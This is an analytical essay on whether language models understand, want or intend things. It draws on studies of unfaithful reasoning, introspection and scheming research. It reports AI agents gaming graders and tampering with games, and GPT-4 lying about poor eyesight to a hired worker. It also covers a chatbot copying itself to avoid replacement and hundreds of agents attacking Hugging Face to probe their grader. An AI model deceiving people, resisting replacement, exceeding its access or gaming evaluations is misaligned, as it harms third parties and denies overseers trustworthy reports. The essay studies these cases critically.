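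On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns a quantity called the permanent. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

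Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify that every step follows from earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 1,000 steps and that each step has ten plausible continuations, only one of which works. Choosing at random, as a Magic 8 ball does, would produce the proof once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A model that chose correctly 99% of the time would produce it about once in 23,000 attempts, and the checker could discard the failures.

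A sceptic can fairly give the checker some of the credit, since the model is often but not always right, and the checker rejects all the bad proofs before publication. But the model still has to write the good ones. Bender may also have meant that nothing in a model's design aims at truth, so any truth in its output is an accident. That might be true of a model trained only to imitate text, but not of one that developers have rewarded for answers a program verified.

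The proofs therefore refute several claims people have made with the word "parrot". A system that settles an open question is not just repeating its training data or putting symbols together "haphazardly". It is also hard to maintain that its skill collapses as soon as it leaves familiar problems.

They do not change the definition. Lean checks a proof purely by its form, so a follower of Bender and Koller can say that the models have shown how far one can get with form alone. If understanding requires a connection with something outside language, a proof about permanents doesn't connect a model with coconuts or windows.

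This defence is harder to make in mathematics, however, because nobody has ever touched a permanent. We judge whether a mathematician understands permanents by what she can do, such as prove new things about them, notice errors and explain why an argument works. If a model does these things as well, a critic who denies that it understands has to name some further connection that the mathematician has with permanents and the model lacks. One candidate is conscious insight, the feeling of seeing why something must be true. That may be a real difference, but it is a different objection from the one about the octopus, which did not involve feeling.

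### Understanding without wanting, and wanting without understanding

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that models only reduce an error during training and do not pursue any goals when they are used. Anyone who concludes that a model doesn't want anything because it doesn't understand needs to show that wanting depends on understanding.

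A person can understand something without wanting to act on it. In 1983 the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuroanatomist Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who hardly moved or spoke after a stroke, although she could do both. After she recovered, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but had had nothing to say. She seems to have understood what people wanted from her without wanting to respond.

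She had wanted things for decades before the stroke, however. A child who never wanted anything might never learn to talk, so wanting could be necessary for acquiring understanding even if it isn't necessary for keeping it. But that would be a fact about how children learn, and a language model acquires whatever understanding it has through training, which adjusts its weights whether or not it wants anything.

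The Othello network is a purer case because it was trained on random legal moves, so none of the "players" in its data were trying to win. It encodes the board well enough to predict which moves are legal, but nothing about its training or its play suggests that it prefers one result to another. If this counts as a small amount of understanding, it is an example of understanding without wants.

Haugeland's followers would not call it understanding, because they think a system has to care whether it gets things right in order to understand. If they are correct, understanding does imply wanting, at least wanting to be right. The stroke patient is an awkward case for them. They could say she still cared a little about what was true, but nothing she did at the time showed it.

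Wanting something requires little understanding. A newborn baby wants milk and understands no language. A chess engine wants to win in the behavioural sense, but it doesn't know that chess is a game or that it has an opponent. A system that wants something does need some way to tell what it wants from what it doesn't, as the baby can tell milk from water and the engine can tell checkmate from stalemate.

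So even if the parrot description were true of the model inside a chess agent, the agent could still want to win in the behavioural sense. It would only need to tell winning positions from losing ones and keep steering towards the winning ones, which it could do even if the model didn't connect the word "queen" to actual queens.

Whether something wants things can also affect how readily we say it understands. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. Eventually he types "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words mean what they seem to mean. Like the octopus, he has had no contact with coconuts, but it is hard to imagine him sending that message without wanting to get out. If he had only ever completed other people's sentences, we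 would probably be less sure. His wanting looks more like evidence that he understands than like part of his understanding.

Understanding limits what a system can want. A dog can want a biscuit, but it can't want to become world chess champion, because it has no way to represent that goal. The same limit applies to the agents that tampered with their games. An agent can want to win fairly only if it can tell a win from a result merely recorded as a win. If it doesn't understand that difference, its cheating doesn't show that it preferred the false win to the real one.

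## What a model's words show about its intentions

Izzy's message from the chamber persuades most people that he wants to get out. Suppose a chess agent writes "I want to win this game" in the middle of a game. This is evidence that the agent wants to win only to the extent that it would have been less likely to write the sentence if it didn't. A model trained on human text might well write it either way.

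When a model says it wants to win a game, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may be continuing a familiar kind of text, since players often write that they want to win. Its developers may have trained it to say such things. The prompt may have cast it as a keen competitor. Or the model may be reporting a state that also guides its moves. Each explanation predicts a different result if the situation changes.

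| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It continues a familiar kind of text | Have the model write the opponent's comments too | The opponent "wants to win" in much the same words |
| Developers trained it to talk like this | Compare versions with different post-training | The sentence comes and goes, while the play stays the same |
| The prompt cast it as a competitor | Delete that description but keep the instruction to play | The sentence disappears |
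| It reports a state that guides its moves | Alter the state inside the network and leave the prompt alone | The sentence and the moves change together |

A model's statement that it wants to win can be true even if it comes from training or a prompt. A child learns the words "I want" from her parents and hears from her coach that she should try to win. She may still be reporting a real wish when she says that she wants to. Likewise, an instruction to win may lead an agent both to pursue a win and to mention it. But a statement that can be traced to training or a prompt is much weaker evidence that the model wants to win. The same goes for denials. A model that developers have trained to write "As an AI, I have no desires" will write that whatever is going on inside it.

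People seldom check any of this before they believe a speaker, because until recently only people produced fluent, relevant language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to seeing faces in clouds and calls it "linguistic pareidolia". Cappelen and Dever think the comparison with older chatbots favours the models, because the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with ChatGPT. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might just produce a stronger illusion, but they also say that attributing a mental state to a machine need not always be wrong.

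### Grice and the intention to communicate

Some philosophers doubt that the agent's sentence means anything. Their doubt goes back to Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained meaning by what speakers intend. Suppose a chess player groans and her opponent concludes that she is losing. He can learn this from the groan whether or not she wanted him to. If she tells him "I'm losing", she intends him to believe it because he recognises that she intends him to. Philosophers call this a communicative intention, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that machine text lacks it.

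In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye develop this thought into an argument with two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

If both premises are true, "I want to win this game" is neither true nor false when a model writes it.

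For premise 1, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the cricket bat. So her intention seems to settle which meaning the word has.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and could belong to many possible languages. A speaker must intend to follow one set of conventions, but need not be able to put that intention into words. If a thought about a flying mammal led Sita to say "bat", she had the required intention.

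For premise 2, they point out that a model receives text as numbered tokens, with the same encoding for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model registers that its numbers stand for language. They add that training is entirely about predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict them.

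Readers still learn things from chatbots, which seems odd if the words are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply an "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about a bat, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and pick the reading most likely to teach them something.

### Replies to the two premises

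*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) presents the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' words are meaningful, meaning requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the words are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever accept it and hold that chatbots do have communicative intentions. The 2026 paper instead denies that meaning requires such intentions.

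Its main evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The answer is meaningful but false, and it loses the point, even though the contestant never intended to say "rats". In another example, a doctor means to text his child a reminder about a test at 4 p.m. but sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

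These cases show that a sentence can mean something its speaker never intended to say. But the contestant and the doctor were trying to say something in English, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the examples and still hold that a speaker must intend to speak the language. The paper's case against that requirement depends on its positive account of words. On this account, whether an utterance is a use of "racket" (for tennis) or "racket" (a noise) depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced it and whether a chain of earlier uses connects that entry to the word's origin. People select words through a fast, unconscious process that often goes wrong, and no intention controls all of it.

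The account also helps against premise 2. "Bat" enters the network in the same form each time, but attention then blends in information from the surrounding words. A trained network shifts its record of "racket" one way when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when "din" and "banging" are. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* cites strong evidence that models distinguish fine shades of word meaning like this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a network may separate two uses of "bat" without knowing what either refers to. That may be right, but their argument would then depend on the network's lack of contact with the world, as the octopus argument did, rather than on ambiguity.

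Their definition of intention is also loose enough that some models may meet it. If an intention only has to be an inner representation that explains the words, Claude's early representation of "rabbit" comes close, because it shaped the line leading up to the rhyme. But this was only a plan to use a word, which falls short of planning to tell someone something.

The 2026 paper agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Reward models score text, and they may not consistently give higher scores to texts that express one particular claim. The scores also reflect what raters liked in general, not what the present user believes. These are good reasons not to take communicative intentions for granted, but both rely on inferring a model's aims from how it was rewarded, which Turner's robot showed to be unreliable.

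Neither view settles whether the agent wants to win, because wanting doesn't require language. A groan has no literal meaning, but it can reveal that a player is losing. Similarly, if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the agent's sentence isn't testimony, but it might still be a sign of what the agent wants. Even if the 2026 paper is right that the sentence means what it normally means in English, the sentence may be false.

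### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

A reasoning model's written thinking may not give the real reasons for its answer. To test this, researchers need a case in which they already know one cause of the answer. They usually ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If a model answers B without the hint but C after reading that an expert favours C, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

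Anthropic researchers ran a study of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six types of hint. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 answers. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Among these cases, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

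How often a model reveals its reasons also depends on the type of hint. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that relied on consistency. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so comparisons within one study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that sway them significantly more often than other models do, across different types of cue.

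One of Young's results looks like concealment. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. But a final answer is a summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. To show suppression, researchers would need to find that answers leave out hints more often than other considerations that mattered just as much.

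Someone who leaves out a cause when explaining a choice may still have had reasons for it. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the right. Asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned the position. They were wrong about what had influenced them, but they did want good stockings. Similarly, a chess agent might write that it moved its queen to threaten mate when a comment in the prompt had led it to choose that move. It could still be playing to win.

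Some researchers test the reasoning more directly by changing it. Young describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. If an agent's notes contain "I want to win" and deleting the sentence doesn't change its moves, the sentence was not guiding them. If its play gets worse, the sentence was influencing its moves, whether or not it also described a state inside the network.

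By late 2026, visible reasoning was a less complete record of how models reached their answers than it had been, because the most advanced models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out the steps.

### Planted thoughts

Hints test whether a model reports outside influences on it. To test whether it can also report what is happening inside it, researchers can change its internal state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first reported in 2025.

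Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for dust. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word itself, and identified the thought correctly. Without the requirement about order, the model could have started talking about dust and then inferred from its own words that the injected thought was about dust.

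Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the pattern at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a researcher injects a thought in half of the trials. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a correct "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%. Any other answer lowers it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.97), or about 45%.

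Lindsey also checked some more mundane explanations. The injections did not increase the model's "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make it say "yes" to everything. To test whether the model reported a thought just to get a chance to mention the word, Lindsey told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same question about injected thoughts and has a similar safeguard in its grading. An answer such as "Yes, I detect a dust" does not count, because the model might mean the substance and not a thought about it.

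In another experiment, which bears more directly on intentions, Lindsey made it look as though Opus 4.1 had answered "bread" where the word made no sense. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model described it as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the transcript. But the report that the word was intentional was wrong, since the model had never chosen to write it.

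Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the experimental set-up is very unlike normal use. Detection also depends on the prompt. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Base models did no better than chance at detecting injections, so the ability seems to depend on post-training.

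The results refute the claim that a model's descriptions of itself can never depend on what is happening inside it. They give much less support to a model's statement that it wants to win. Opus 4.1 almost never reports an injected thought when there isn't one, but nobody knows how often an agent without wants would write that it wants to win. The rate could be high, because such sentences are common in human text.

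### When speaking is all a model does

We often check what people say against what they do. If a player says she doesn't care about tomorrow's game but stays up half the night preparing for it, we conclude that she does care. This check is hard to apply to a model that only exchanges text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that such a model has no clear distinction between acting and speaking. If it writes in one conversation that it wants to win and in another that it would prefer a draw, neither statement counts as conduct against which we could check the other.

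The contradiction doesn't show that the model lied, either. The new context may have changed what it believes, or it may have taken the new prompt as an invitation to play a part. Smith and colleagues think of belief, desire and action as a triangle, where knowing two corners often lets you work out the third. When a dog stares at unattended food, we know what it wants, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes. With a language model, we may be unsure about both its beliefs and its desires, and then the same text fits many combinations of the two. "I don't mind losing" could come from a model that wants to lose, from one that wants to win and hopes to relax its opponent, or from one that wants neither.

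They suggest that agents are easier to study, because an agent has more opportunities to do something that contradicts its words. If a chess agent writes that it wants a draw and then turns one down to play for mate, we can compare what it wrote with what it did. The agent's moves are also text, but they count as actions because they affect the game.

Actions can be misleading too. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it is probably following a habit. Similarly, an agent that writes "I'd be happy with a draw" would look more like a strategist if it wrote this only to opponents who could read it.

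### What the ape-language studies got wrong

In the 1970s, psychologists taught signs to chimpanzees to find out whether apes could learn a language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would produce sentences. When Terrace reviewed recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

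In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They see the same risks in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They want that research to continue but avoid these mistakes.

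The swan story is weak evidence because nobody can say how often Washoe would have made the same two signs by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes the same problem in a program. One coin toss determines whether the program writes that it will trade on inside information, and another determines whether it writes that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will make the trade and hide it, although nothing in the program favours deception. A researcher who published only those outputs would seem to have found a program that schemes.

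Better experiments need to compare falsehoods that would benefit the model with falsehoods that would not. Suppose a model plays a stock trader and later must report whether it used an illegal tip. Denying a trade that happened protects its gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. A model that favours both falsehoods equally is merely unreliable, but if it favours only the useful one, that is some evidence that the advantage is part of the cause. Shkolnikov also recommends looking at the model's probabilities as well as its output, because sampling can produce a falsehood even when the model gives the truth a higher probability.

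Shkolnikov's own experiments, on two families of models, found mixed evidence of deception. Models sometimes behaved in ways that looked deceptive without the mechanism people would assume was causing it. But other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect whether a model favoured a misleading answer.

A description of a model's behavior can also assume an intention before anyone has tested for one. "The model schemed to avoid shutdown" assumes the model had a goal, while "the model copied a file after reading that it would be replaced" leaves that open. Freire and colleagues note that even an ordinary verb such as "says" can encourage readers to see an intentional speaker. Avoiding all such words would be clumsy, and would make a real goal harder to describe if researchers found one. Researchers need only report what the system did before arguing that a word like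 "schemed" fits.

The comparison with apes has limits. Researchers could not raise Nim again with a single change to his upbringing, but they can run a model thousands of times and change one sentence of its prompt. Nim's case is also weak support for the claim that models want nothing. When he signed for an orange, he may have been copying his teacher, but he did want the orange, as people knew from the way he went after fruit. His signs failed to show that he had a language.

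### Frightening stories

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told the story of how GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports from the transcripts that researchers had told the model to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and dealt with the website on its behalf. When the model lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve the puzzles.

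Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that it would be replaced, and concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay also examines the transcripts, in which researchers had told the chatbot to pursue renewable energy at all costs and added that "Nothing else matters". They also gave it a company email explaining that its replacement would not serve that goal, and spelled out how it could copy itself.

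These details badly weaken both stories as evidence that AI systems have developed wishes of their own, because the prompts supplied the goals and much of the means. Like Shanahan and colleagues, the essay compares chatbots to improvisers. It also suggests that companies tell such stories because fear is good advertising.

But the prompts don't explain everything, because nobody told GPT-4 to claim that it couldn't see well. Quanta Magazine says the excuse was statistically likely because the internet is full of complaints about these puzzles from visually impaired people. The excuse was also well suited to keeping the worker on the job, and both explanations could be true. Researchers could test them by telling the model beforehand that the worker is glad to help robots. If the model still claimed to have poor eyesight, it would probably be repeating a familiar excuse. If it told the truth,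 the original lie would look more like a way to get the worker's help.

Hinton told the magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like that. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop her. This is a good objection to the idea that every goal leads to a struggle for survival. It applies less well to Hinton's chatbot, because a person who fetches coffee cares about many other things, while the chatbot's prompt gave it only one thing to care about.

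Where a goal came from matters for whether a system has wishes of its own, but much less to anyone the system harms. Mitchell doubts that these systems want to survive but, like Shanahan and colleagues, warns that they could do catastrophic damage with access to a bank account "even if they're just role-playing". The essay concludes that we have no reason to fear that AI will trick or destroy us to avoid being shut down, unless we tell it to. That exception is large, because anyone can prompt an agent to reach its goal at all costs, and the agent may act the same way whether the writer is running a test or means it.

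## What a model's conduct and inner workings show about its goals

An agent may write that it wants to win only because players often write such things. Its behaviour when something gets in its way is harder to explain as imitation, and we judge animals on the same evidence. A dog that wants a ball under a sofa keeps reaching for it, goes round to the other side if its paw is too short, and stops once it has the ball. It would also give up eventually if it saw someone carry the ball out of the room.

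The dog shows the usual behavioural signs of a goal. It persists, finds another way when one fails, and stops when it gets what it wanted or learns that it can't.

Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal, since a fly may hit the same windowpane for an hour. Trying a new method when one fails is better evidence. A chess agent that loses its connection might try to reconnect, look for another address for the site and finally ask the user for help. These actions have little in common except that each might let the game continue.

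The point at which a system stops helps to show which result it was after. Two people running towards a station may look the same until the last train pulls out. Then the one who wanted to catch it stops running, while the one who is out for exercise carries on.

### Measuring how much an aim explains

Dennett's test for a goal was whether assuming one helps us predict what a system will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number by comparing two forecasts of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system picks among its options at random. The other assumes that it is pursuing a particular result, with whatever level of skill fits its behaviour best. The measure is the average gain from using the second forecast:

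goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action, given the aim) − ln(1 / number of options)]

The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss figures given earlier, since both use natural logarithms.

Take a position with four legal moves, only one of which wins. A player picks the winning move 90% of the time and each of the others one time in thirty. To get the forecast that assumes an aim, give the winning move a weight of exp(k) and every other move a weight of 1, then divide by the total. The number k stands for skill. At k = 0 all four moves are equally likely, and at k = 3.3 the winning move has a weight of 27 and a probability of 27/30, which matches this player exactly. The average logarithm of the probabilities is then

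0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(1/30) ≈ −0.43

A random forecast gives ln(1/4), or about −1.39. The gain is therefore about 0.95 nats, on a scale where a player who moved at random would score 0 and one who always found the win would score 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. They also prove that a system scores zero for any result it cannot affect. A model that assigns probabilities to the moves of a finished game therefore scores zero for the aim of making White win, however well it predicts White's moves. This fits what Sutton said about pretraining.

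Oddly, a system that reliably brings about the worst result scores as high as one that reliably brings about the best. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a result is an accident, and they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two systems.

The comparison with chance is the bigger problem for the dispute about language models. People who say that a model only predicts text expect it to play what people would play, not to move at random. Suppose 80% of people find the winning move in this position, and the rest split equally among the other three moves. A forecast based on human play then has an average log score of −0.47. Assuming that the model has an aim improves on that forecast by only 0.04 nats, compared with 0.95 over chance.

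A harder position would separate the two explanations much better. If only 10% of people find the winning move and the agent finds it 90% of the time, assuming the agent has an aim predicts its choice better than the forecast of human play does, by about 1.76 nats on that move alone. A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is good evidence that a model isn't choosing at random, but whether it is also evidence against text prediction depends on the positions used.

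*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a more basic objection: nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Somebody does have to choose which goals to test. MacDermott and colleagues have a version of their measure for unknown goals, which searches a class of candidates, but a researcher still has to pick the class. If it is broad enough, it will include goals as empty as the lectern's supposed goal of staying put. Once someone has named a goal and a rival explanation, though, researchers can test objectively which of them better predicts the next hundred moves.

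### Separating effort from ability

A beginner may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but he scores 0.05 if he finds the winning move only 40% of the time in the four-move position. The measure doesn't distinguish a player who doesn't care about winning from one who isn't good enough.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a goal that someone has given it:

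goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. The model has a measuring tool that is usually off by several per cent, and the instructions explain that repeated measurements give a better estimate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. They beat the random average by 1.5 centimetres when they could have beaten it by 2, so the model's score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measured less accurately and built shorter towers could still score 1 if they were as tall as its measuring ability allowed.

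The researchers estimated a model's full ability by testing each part of the job separately. They asked the model only to find a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. They did the same for other jobs, such as dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.

Most of the eight models did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

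The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. In a separate test of persistence, a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that had scored higher on the other tasks also tended to rebuild more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its full ability.

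A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. A player who rushes an endgame to catch a bus still wants to win, and a model may also have competing aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully.

A high score also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal. It shows that the model works diligently towards whatever goal the prompt supplies, which can change from one prompt to the next. Even repeated measurements can mislead, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output.

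These tests took place in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had agents with the opposite problem of hardly ever giving up.

### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

The 1,200 agents that built a message board during OpenAI's cybersecurity test asked one another for help, and about 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cheung notes that early reports were wrong about the motive.

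On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a different account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and had examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

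They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got their answers, and they expected it to fail them for cheating. So they looked for information about the grader, which they hoped to find on Hugging Face, among other places.

The agents were wrong about the grader. The version OpenAI used checked only the answer, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that none of their further work raised their scores.

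The mistake makes the incident unusually informative, because different aims would have led the agents to stop at different points.

| Possible aim | When an agent with this aim would stop | What many of the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task as set | On concluding that it was impossible | Looked for ways to cheat |
| Get hold of the expected answer | On getting it | Carried on, in many cases for days |
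| Get the grader to accept the answer | On believing that the grader would accept it | Carried on, because they believed it would not |

The last aim fits best. It also fits Stalnaker's definition of desire, under which a person who wants a result acts in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. The early account named the wrong goal. This matters because hiding the answers more carefully would stop an agent that wanted them, but would do little about one that already had them and was worried about the grader.

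Wijk and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive. The model identified an interest in the grader in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30%.

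These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check them closely and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of their analysis, had also taken part in the incident. Written reasoning can also omit what drove a choice. Many agents carried on after they had the answer, which is stronger evidence than any of these labels.

OpenAI's figures show that the behaviour depended heavily on obstacles. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved. Some of this difference may arise because agents that fail keep working and have longer to find a message board. But it is also what you would expect if most agents looked for other means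 only when the ordinary ones failed.

The wish to pass explains only part of the agents' behavior. In the same sample of 100, 21 agents expressed a wish to help the others. Some ruined their own chances by running experiments that could benefit only the others, and one wrote that sacrificing itself was rational because its prospects were already close to zero. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them.

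An agent that cared only about its own result would not do this. These agents may have taken on a shared goal, treated other agents' messages as instructions, or carried over a habit of cooperation from training in which OpenAI had agents work in teams. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by sending some agents a request for help that came with no instruction, and others an instruction that helped nobody.

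### The dispute over goal-language

The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends talk of goals in cases like this because it describes a complicated pattern of behaviour briefly and yields testable claims about what the system would have done if things had been different.

The incident illustrates both. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and we can explain a large part of them by saying that the agents were trying to get the grader to accept their answers. This explanation also implies that most of the agents would have submitted an answer and stopped if OpenAI had told them, truthfully, that the grader checked only the answer. If they had carried on anyway, the explanation would be wrong. Saying that the agents were predicting text gives us no reason to expect either result.

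Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to the way the AI industry uses such descriptions. Besides the intentional stance, Dennett described a design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what its makers designed it to do. Salvaggio uses "radical intentionalists" to mean people who treat the intentional stance as the only explanation worth pursuing. In his view, this shifts responsibility from the companies that design the systems to the systems themselves.

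Salvaggio's example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a general strategy to understand how they would be graded. Salvaggio complains that Coxon describes the model as an independent actor and doesn't ask how commercial pressure shaped it. But Coxon's description of the motive agrees with what Wijk and colleagues found and is more accurate than OpenAI's first account. It may be incomplete, but Salvaggio gives no reason to think it false.

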